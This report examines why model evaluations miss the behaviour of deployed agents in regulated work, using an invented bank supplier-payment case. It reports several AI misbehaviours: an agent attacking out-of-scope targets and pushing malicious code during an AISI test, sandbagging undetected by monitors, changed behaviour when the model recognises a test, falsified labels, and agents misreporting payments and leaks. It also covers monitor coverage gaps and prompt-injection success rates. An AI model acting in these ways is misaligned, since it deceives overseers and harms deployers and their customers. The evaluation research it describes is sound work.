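# Why tests of frontier AI models miss what deployed agents do in regulated work

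## What a model evaluation tests and what a deployed agent does

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Most are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Before such a model goes on sale, its developer and a few outside bodies run model evaluations, which test the model either by itself or in an environment that the testers have built. A bank, insurer or hospital that buys access to the model connects it to its own email, databases and payment systems and gives it work that used to pass through several people. The organisation is then running a system that the testers did not examine, and it has to explain itself to a regulator if the work goes wrong.

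A model alone can only produce output. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model a task. The model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the work is finished. Each request is a tool call, a structured message to read or change something in another system. The harness usually writes the log as well.

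### A supplier payment

The following example is invented, including its two rules, and it recurs throughout. A bank buys its printing from an outside firm. One morning an email arrives from the firm's address. The firm has moved its account, the email gives the new details, and it asks the bank to use them for an invoice of £48,200 that falls due that day. The bank has given the job of paying suppliers to an agent, which proceeds as follows:

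1. It reads the email and finds the matching invoice.
2. It replaces the old account number in the supplier file with the new one.
3. It prepares a payment of £48,200 to the supplier.
4. It asks a member of the accounts staff for approval. She sees the supplier's name, the invoice and the amount, all of them correct, and approves.
5. It releases the money.

The bank has two rules for such payments. Someone must confirm changed bank details through an independent contact, such as by calling a phone number that was on file before the email came. The same person may not both change a payee's details and release a payment to that payee.

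The bank's software permits every call in the sequence. The agent is allowed to read the mailbox, edit the supplier file, prepare payments, ask for approval and release what a human has approved. Yet the payment breaks both rules, because nobody phoned the supplier and the same agent changed the account number (step 2) and released the money (step 5). An inspector who checked the software calls one at a time would find nothing wrong, since the first fault is a missing phone call and the second shows only when steps 2 and 5 are compared. The email may have been genuine, but the bank does not know because nobody asked the supplier.

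An action chain is the whole sequence of tool calls, results, approvals and consequences that belongs to one piece of work. An effect is a lasting change outside the model. The main effects here are the new account number and the payment. The system of record is the authoritative database in which the bank registers an effect. For the payment, this is the payments ledger, even if the agent reports something different in its closing message. The bank is the deployer, since it put the agent to work and answers to the regulator for it.

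### What a system card contains

Developers publish their evaluations of a new model in a long document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September and revised several times that month, is a good example. Astra was then the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. The tests in the card differ a great deal in the setup around the model and in what counts as a good result.

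| Test | Harness and tools | What the testers score | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | A written question, sometimes with an image | Whether the model picks every true statement and no false one | 55.8% |
| Known jailbreak prompts on cybersecurity | The model without production safeguards | Share of attacks refused | 91.5% |
| 262 reverse-engineering problems | Program files that the model can inspect and probe | Whether the model meets all six objectives in at least one of four attempts | 99.2% |
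| Tasks in workplace applications | Realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software | Share of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions | 3.4%, or 3.0% with a confirmation policy |
| 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's production harness, with tool results from a language model | Flags for serious misbehaviour | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| Simulated cybersecurity challenges, run by the UK AI Security Institute | Other language models simulate every tool call | Whether the model attacks targets outside its assignment | 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with a stricter brief |

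The virology test is a hard exam on which 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI tests medical ability in a similar way, by scoring written answers against a rubric. Astra scored 64.7 points on the version for clinicians, which gives a hospital evidence about the quality of its advice but not about whether an agent built on Astra would enter a dose in the right patient's chart.

In tests of dangerous knowledge, a refusal lowers the score, so OpenAI also gives a figure that counts refusals as successes. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 63.3% to 90.0%. In jailbreak tests, where an attacker tries to get round the model's rules, a refusal counts as a success. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests and its main tests of safe responses without the filters and monitors used in production, because it reasonably wants to know whether the model's underlying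 behaviour is sound. The tested system therefore differs slightly from the one customers use. Refusal tests also show little about the supplier payment, because nothing in it is a request that a model ought to refuse.

In the tests of cyber and engineering skill, the model does act, using tools such as debuggers in an isolated environment, and the testers look mainly at what it achieved. Success in one attempt out of four is a fair measure of what a model can do at its best, but how often it fails is more useful to a bank.

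The tasks in workplace applications are the closest to the bank's case. OpenAI designed them to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Adding the policy to the old model therefore reduced the rate about as much as replacing it with Astra and leaving the policy out. The UK institute's test was just as sensitive to wording. The attacks nearly vanished when the testers wrote in the brief that the internet was off limits.

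An agent can follow a confirmation policy faithfully and still make the supplier payment. In the example, it stopped at step 4 and a human approved. A test for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, would not necessarily help either, because the printer's email, even if a fraudster wrote it, asks for exactly the work that the agent is there to do. Prompt injection is still a real danger. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran 1,810 such attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, and some of them aimed at unauthorised financial transactions. With 15 attempts at each scenario, OpenAI estimates a success rate of 8.5%, a large improvement on the 27.0% for Sol.

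The replay of past coding tasks is the most ambitious of these tests, because it uses the same harness as OpenAI's own staff. For each task, the testers kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra produce only the last turn. A language model simulated the results of Astra's tool calls, running code in a reconstructed workspace where that helped. To check realism, the testers gave another model pairs of histories, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it could not tell them apart. OpenAI treats the test as a signal of risk within the company, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere, since outside customers do different work. However realistic the simulation, a payment sent to a simulated tool leaves no entry in any ledger, so the testers can score what the model tried to do but not what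 happened to anyone's money.

OpenAI recognizes that actions that look harmless can combine to cause harm. In the section on cyber misuse, it describes users who assemble a harmful operation from individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts or tools. Unlike those users, nobody at the bank intends harm in the supplier payment.

### What the bank adds

One model can take more than one form before it reaches a customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers a single model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The configuration for general use has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

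The deployer then builds a system around the model. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes this system as the complete product, with document retrieval, input and output filters, tools, memory and sometimes other agents. The possible failures depend on what the deployer builds. A customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, whereas an agent may process the wrong refund or claim to have processed one when it has not. For this reason, the institute warns that a high place on a public leaderboard does not guarantee that a model, or a system built on it, is fit for deployment.

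El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that an agent produces a trajectory of decisions, tool calls and changes of state, and that the prompt format, settings and execution context are part of what an evaluator measures. If so, a score applies to a model under particular conditions and may not hold if they change. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, goes further and treats readiness for production as a property of the entire system, including the arrangements for approval, monitoring and rollback. Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the testing tool that the paper presents, so the paper's proposed readiness index needs independent confirmation, but its inventory of what surrounds a model is useful regardless.

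At the bank, that inventory begins with the prompts. Somebody writes the agent's standing instructions, which may spell out the rule on independent confirmation or say only that supplier records should be up to date. Somebody also chooses the tools and describes each one to the model. The inventory also includes permissions, and in the example a single account can both edit the supplier file and release payments. If the bank had split those rights between two accounts, the same model with the same test scores would have got no further than step 4.

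The agent also uses the bank's own data, including a supplier file whose phone number may be years out of date and a mailbox that anyone can write to. If the agent has a memory, it may hold a note from the spring that this printer's messages are reliable. The staff are also part of the system. The woman who approved the payment may have received forty such requests before lunch, on a screen that did not show when the account number last changed.

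All of this changes over time. Staff reword the prompts, a software vendor alters the ledger's interface, and the developer replaces the model, sometimes without changing its name. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for older models may differ from the figures it first published, because they may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

Some of the developer's protection also depends on how a bank connects to the model, so two banks using the same model could have different safeguards. OpenAI has a monitor that checks Astra for actions beyond what the user intended and can halt the work. It covers the Responses API, one of the interfaces companies use to build on the model, but not the older Chat Completions API. Some Responses requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. For those, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one trajectory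 or pause the conversation automatically.

### What makes a setting regulated

In this report, a setting is regulated when a named party must be able to show afterwards what an agent did, under what authority and with what result. Legal duties vary by sector and country, but they tend to share this requirement, which is what matters for assurance.

For the supplier payment, the bank would have to show when the account number was changed and when the money was released. It would have to show which permissions allowed these actions, who approved them, and preferably what information the approver had at the time. It would also need the ledger entry and the account that received the funds. An insurer would need similar evidence for a settled claim, as would a hospital for an altered prescription. All of them depend on the record, which is whatever somebody stored about the action chain and can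 still read.

A system card cannot provide any of this and was not designed to. Astra's 4.3% is the rate of unauthorised transactions across a set of test tasks. It helps a bank choose between models, but it doesn't answer the regulator's question about a single payment on a particular morning.

Some people think assurance for such agents should come from testing the model before release, others from testing the whole deployed system, and others from supervising the agent while it operates. They disagree about whether test results carry over to deployment, whether a chain of individually safe steps is itself safe, and whether anyone can check the record of what the agent did.

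## The case for testing the model before release

The bank that paid the printer shares its model with thousands of other organisations. If the model has a serious fault, such as a readiness to deceive the people it works for, all of them get it at the same time. Supporters of testing before release conclude that someone should look for such faults once, in the model itself. OpenAI holds a version of this view. For a model released as widely as Astra, it regards the model's own alignment, meaning its tendency to stay within what its developer and users intend, as the main protection against harmful behaviour, and monitoring in operation as an additional layer.

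Few customers could do the testing themselves. A bank can check whether an agent reads invoices correctly, but finding out whether a model could break into a well-defended network takes specialists, isolated computers and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Ordinary customers also lack access to the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, says evaluators should see both.

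Even governments are short of capacity. The US government centre that assesses new models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Testing a model before release also lets the developer respond to faults by delaying the model, retraining it, adding safeguards or withholding it. A bank that discovers a fault later can stop using the model, but it cannot keep others from using it. In its 2026 statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that some risks now appear even earlier, during development. OpenAI has responded by requiring Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff can use them widely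 as coding agents.

However, outside testers need the developer's permission. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the UK institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. A bank that uses pre-release tests therefore depends mostly on those run by the developer.

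### Testing with the safeguards off

Outside testers looking for severe risks often switch off some of the model's protections, as OpenAI does in its jailbreak tests. AISI, for example, can disable the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and it acknowledges that its test conditions therefore differ from public use.

The unrealistic conditions are deliberate. An attacker may find a way round a filter, and a filter may fail or be missing from a customer interface. If the model cannot do the harmful thing even with the filters off, nobody has to rely on them. If it can, the developer learns how much the filters have to block.

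This argument holds only if the testers see everything the model can do. If a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the worst case will look better than it is. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. This finding does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score on a dangerous skill weaker evidence that a model lacks that skill.

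The September test of Astra by the UK's AISI, with its 60 simulated attacks on outside targets, is a good example of a search for worst cases. AISI chose challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident. It reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A bank would be unlikely to discover this tendency while using Astra to pay invoices.

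Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). This matters at the bank because a request for approval is the last control before the agent can move money.

Running such tests is risky. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems, and its staff found that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. According to OpenAI, AISI had left internet access on so that agents could work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. The staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations. A deployer that ran the same test would need to monitor its agents just as closely, which is another reason to leave such tests to specialists.

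### When the model can tell that it is a test

In the simulated attacks, Astra often reasoned that the environment might not be real, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be simulated, the institute can learn much less from the test about how it would treat real ones. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits there.

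Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which may change its behaviour. Apollo Research describes an experiment that measured this change in o3, an older OpenAI model. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and counted covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that the model conceals. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

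A model can also recognize that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined the internal activations of the model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators without access to a model's internals to assume that awareness is always present and affects their results.

Apollo's own tests of Astra had this problem. Astra's reasoning referred to being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction, because the model often showed awareness of being tested and testing lasted only three days.

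In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how easily a model can recognise ordinary tests. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use by customers, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each one. The copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the test, compared with 5.38% of the customer conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the customer conversations mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

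These figures describe what GPT-5.2 can detect when asked. Without being asked, it raised the possibility of an evaluation far less often. In alignment tests, its reasoning included a statement that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. In production, the rate was 0.018%. Even so, the gap between testing and production is large enough to cast doubt on any test that is recognizable as a test.

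### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer is deployment simulation, which it announced in June 2026 and set out in full in the July paper by Williams and colleagues. It is the method behind the replay of past coding tasks with Astra, and it has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it. What remains is the prefix.
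2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next response to each prefix.
3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. **Grade and freeze.** Another model, working from fixed instructions, labels each response for each kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags becomes the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

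The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. For example, suppose the graders flag 20 of every 100,000 simulated responses because the model claims to have run a search that it did not run. The forecast for real use is then 20 per 100,000, and if the real rate turns out to be 30, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

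The last step distinguishes this method from most tests in a system card. A refusal rate on difficult prompts does not predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, so events after release can hardly contradict it. A forum summary of the work, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calls for safety tests to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

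Replaying conversations also solves much of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, at least for chat. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to its rate for real ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool results. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results for GPT-5.4 use the second set.

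The simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with an older method, Challenging Prompts, which tests each model on conversations that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts for its system cards and launch decisions. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

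The 13 cases span three successive releases, and only the forecasts for the last release were blind. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not detect any change. The comparison therefore reflects the older method's weakness as much as the new method's strength, though developers had been relying on the older method.

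Predicting the actual rate was harder. The selection below, from the results of Williams and colleagues, gives the number of incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have completed work that is incomplete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
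| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. False statements about tools more than tripled from one model to the next, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. A bank about to move its payment agent to the new model would have wanted that warning, because such an agent might report a payment that isn't in the ledger.

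The method did worst on the behaviour in the last row, which the researchers call calculator hacking. It underpredicted how often GPT-5.4 would do this by a factor of 21, whereas simply assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that rates stay the same across the 20 categories, but their statistical test did not support this (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the old rate was a good guess. The simulation came closer to the new rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

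The simulation also predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts, with a closer forecast in 6 of 9 categories, but the evidence is thin. The p-value is 0.047, and the researchers do not treat it as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the older method's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The same test gave a p-value of 0.13 with the forecasts filed before the release.

To find the source of the errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Since the model and its users were the same, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment did cause most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses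 and the production software, and they have since addressed it. The diagnosis is plausible, but only another blind forecast can confirm that the large errors are gone.

In its one success, the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. The researchers describe this as limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

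The researchers also tested whether outsiders could use the method without OpenAI's private data, by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. An independent tester could therefore get a rough forecast without the developer's logs. But the researchers checked this only for chat, and they say agents would need a separate study.

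### Simulating the tools

A chat model can answer a replayed message with text alone, but an agent needs files, databases and websites to act on. The ones the original agent used have usually changed by the time of the replay. Testers also cannot run an unreleased model on the live versions, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of tool calls, as OpenAI later did for Astra. They tried this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing trajectories for which they still had the full state of the code.

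The simulator had the original trajectory, so it could return the same result for an identical call and reproduce a temporary network failure. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to some network services.

The researchers then ran the same kind of realism test as in the Astra replay, with a version of GPT-5.4 as the judge. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. The second result is better evidence because it concerns the behaviour the method is supposed to predict.

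Near-perfect realism has been harder to sustain. In the replay of coding tasks with Astra, the equivalent score was 42.6%, which OpenAI considers more informative because the original traffic came from a mix of models. Evaluation awareness also returned, appearing in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated trajectories, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI checked the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. The comparison between the two models therefore holds, but the rise in awareness makes Astra's absolute rate of serious flags less certain.

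A reply to the forum summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to mention evaluations when a tool throws an error or something unexpected happens, such as a file changing after the model last looked at it. Both also happen in real work, so models would still sometimes mention evaluations even in a perfect simulation.

### What the method leaves out in regulated work

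OpenAI's researchers acknowledge several limits. First, they do not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the bank's agent handled a million payments a year with one message each, a failure at that rate would happen five times a year. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias. Even this would miss dangers from a new ability that old conversations never bring out.

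Forecasts also depend on the graders, some of which rely on the model's reasoning to detect what it is doing. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. If that trend continues, a falling measured rate of deception could mean that models deceive less or that graders miss more of it. Users may also change their habits, especially when a new model can do things the old one could not.

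The researchers expect engineering to fix other problems. They regard the mismatch with production software as solved, and they think using more recent conversations would reduce errors caused by changes in how people use the model. They see the tool simulator as a promising way to test agents.

A bank has further reasons for caution. The main study excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API through which companies build their own products. It also excludes conversations with file attachments, and many invoices arrive as attachments. The researchers say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic, hardly any of which would resemble a payment agent's work. The 20 categories also don't include anything like paying a supplier without independently confirming its new account. OpenAI points out that the technique could measure any behaviour, so someone could write a grader for this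 one, provided the grader could see the relevant steps.

The study's graders label only the last turn of each conversation. In the supplier payment, the agent stops at step 4 to ask for approval, and the approval starts a new turn. A replay from that point would keep everything the old model had done, including the change of account number. The new model would decide only whether to release a payment that a human had just approved, and a grader labelling only that turn would probably flag nothing. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, although OpenAI says it may become important for realism. Anthropic has also called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, as Business Standard reported in November.

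The customer's own systems are the hardest thing to reproduce. OpenAI could rebuild the setting for its coding agents because it owned the code and knew which version each employee had been using. Williams and colleagues say the same approach could work outside coding wherever the necessary files are available. OpenAI does not have those files for the supplier payment. The bank holds the supplier file as it stood that morning, the permissions on the agent's account and the payments ledger.

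## The case for testing the whole deployed system

Supporters of system testing think a bank should test its agent against copies of the bank's own systems, which OpenAI can't do. They argue that a bank approves a specific configuration for a specific job, such as paying suppliers. That configuration includes the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and the staff who approve payments and handle exceptions. A model that summarises meetings well may be unfit to move money. Its fitness to move money may also depend on whether the bank's software requires a phone call.

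On this view, a single pass mark would make little sense. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, rules out a universal baseline in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), and leaves each organisation to set its own.

### Building the test

The guide from Singapore AISI adapts IMDA's method, and a bank could follow it for the supplier payment.

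The testers first ask how the agent could fail, which safeguards already exist, and what each failure would mean for the organisation and its legal position. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists factors that make a failure worse, including access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

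At the bank, paying the printer twice is a nuisance because the printer can return the money, but a payment to a fraudster may be irreversible. Releasing money to an unconfirmed account is a failure even if the account turns out to be genuine, because it breaks the bank's own rule. Singapore AISI recommends identifying such unacceptable failures in advance. If one occurs in testing, the developers have to fix it and test again, however good the average score. For lesser faults, such as needless questions to staff, the testers can compare the agent with its previous version or with human performance.

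In the test environment, the testers should reach the agent as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but isolated from live systems. For the supplier payment, they need a copy of the supplier file with its outdated phone numbers, a mailbox, a test ledger and an agent account with the real account's permissions. They also need the real approval screen. The employee in the example approved the payment because her screen showed nothing wrong, and a more informative screen in the test would hide that fault. In a case study on the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work. Here the testers would try to release a payment without approval, and then to release one from the account that had just changed the payee's details.

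The agent then does whole tasks, from the arrival of the email to the release of the money. Some emails should be genuine and some fraudulent. In some cases the file should contain no phone number, so testers can see whether the agent refers the matter to staff. In others the approver should refuse, or the payment tool should return an error. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, written with help from subject experts.

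Afterwards, the testers inspect what has changed. *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a post by Banerjee from the software company Salesforce, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund when it never called the refund tool. Salesforce's test suite therefore checks the customer database after each task. It fails an agent that alters the wrong record or uses a forbidden tool, even if the refund is correct. The strongest model in its published results passed 96% of the easy tasks and 66% of the hard ones.

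The bank's testers would look for one payment of £48,200 in the test ledger and one changed record in the supplier file. They also have to check the order of events, because if the email was genuine, the ledger looks the same whether or not anyone phoned the printer. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence if the workflow is fixed, and checking milestones and the final state if the agent may choose its own route. The bank's agent can find the invoice by any route, but the confirmation has to come before the payment.

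Finally, the testers repeat each task, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A useful measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^10 of about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the bank's agent obtained confirmation 90% of the time, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one unconfirmed payment in a month with ten changed accounts.

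### Twelve routine tasks in two test setups

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea applied much of this method in a joint test published in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) examines whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved.

Each institute designed six tasks. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with an outside company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it works from include a private remark about suing that company. Other tasks include handling a refund, booking a flight and writing public help articles from internal support records. The institutes built agents on three unnamed large models. Each institute ran every task ten times with each model, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the results.

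The grader answered between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions per task. Some were about correctness, such as whether the meeting was at the right time, and others were about safety, such as whether an email to the outside company mentioned the lawsuit. If the agent never sent the email, the grader marked the safety question as not applicable, so that an agent could not earn a good safety score by failing to do the work.

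The agents met 74% to 94% of the individual criteria for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the setup. The share of runs without any fault was far lower, as shown below.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
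| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Doing the job well did not guarantee safety. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not disclose. Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. One agent handling a refund told the customer about confidential risk flags on her account, then recorded that it had not revealed them. Another clicked the payment button on a flight-booking site, claimed to see a confirmation that its tools had never shown, and entered both flights in a calendar. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would have passed both runs.

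The institutes used the same tasks and models but built their software separately. The simulated user talked with the agent directly in Singapore's setup, but in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore used imitation or locally installed tools, while Korea used live or locally installed ones. They also set different limits on the length of a run, and Singapore's results exclude 17 runs of Korea's tasks that hit the limit.

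Most of the results in the table are close, but model B did much better on Singapore's tasks when Singapore ran them. Its safety was nearly perfect in both setups, so the gap came from how often it completed the work correctly. The study does not isolate the cause. On Korea's tasks, B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's setup, but A met the most in Korea's. A bank choosing a model on that measure could have picked either one, depending on who ran the test. The main safety problem was more consistent across setups, since A and C also did badly with the pushy customer in Korea's.

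Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of Singapore's criteria and 95.6% of Korea's. The simulated users were less reliable. In one flight-booking run, the agent said it could not find the reservation, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number. A simulated approver at the bank might vouch for a phone call that nobody had made.

The test shows that agents can leak data in realistic surroundings even when no one attacks them. But the institutes built those surroundings, so the leak rates do not describe any particular company's deployed system.

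### Screening a bank's support agents

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Nubank, a digital bank with roughly 140 million customers. The bank's AI agents answer questions about payment cards and can order replacements. Before trying a new version on real customers, the developers run it through conversations in a simulator called Snowglobe.

The simulator plays the customer and also answers the agent's tool calls. If the agent looks up a delivery, the simulator returns an invented result in the correct format, consistent with earlier results in the same conversation. The developers run the current agent and the proposed replacement under the same settings, and a language model grades both. If the replacement meets a criterion fixed in advance, it becomes eligible for a live trial. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes.

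The simulation revealed failed tool calls and a server that lacked a tool-call parser, the component that turns a model's output into a request to a tool. The developers were also considering replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The agent failed to retrieve the right status information in 2.4% of simulated conversations with GPT-5.2 and 35.2% with Qwen3.5, although Qwen3.5 did better on two other measures. The developers reduced these failures by revising the prompts before the live trial. In that trial, the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

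That share is a questionable target for regulated work. A payment agent should ask staff for help when it has no trusted phone number, but that would lower its score. When the developers compared earlier versions of the agent in simulation, they had the grader count only unnecessary transfers to staff, which is a better measure.

To see how realistic the simulation was, the team compared it with 4,000 real conversations from four versions of an older agent. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only four versions to rank. Simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

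The simulation stops at the tool boundary, where a request would leave the agent and enter another system. The simulator mocks tools that store or change anything, answering in their place, while read-only sources such as a knowledge base may stay live. The developers do this to keep tests away from production data, and they leave testing the tools themselves to other methods. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that backend behaviour, delays, lasting changes and side effects remain untested.

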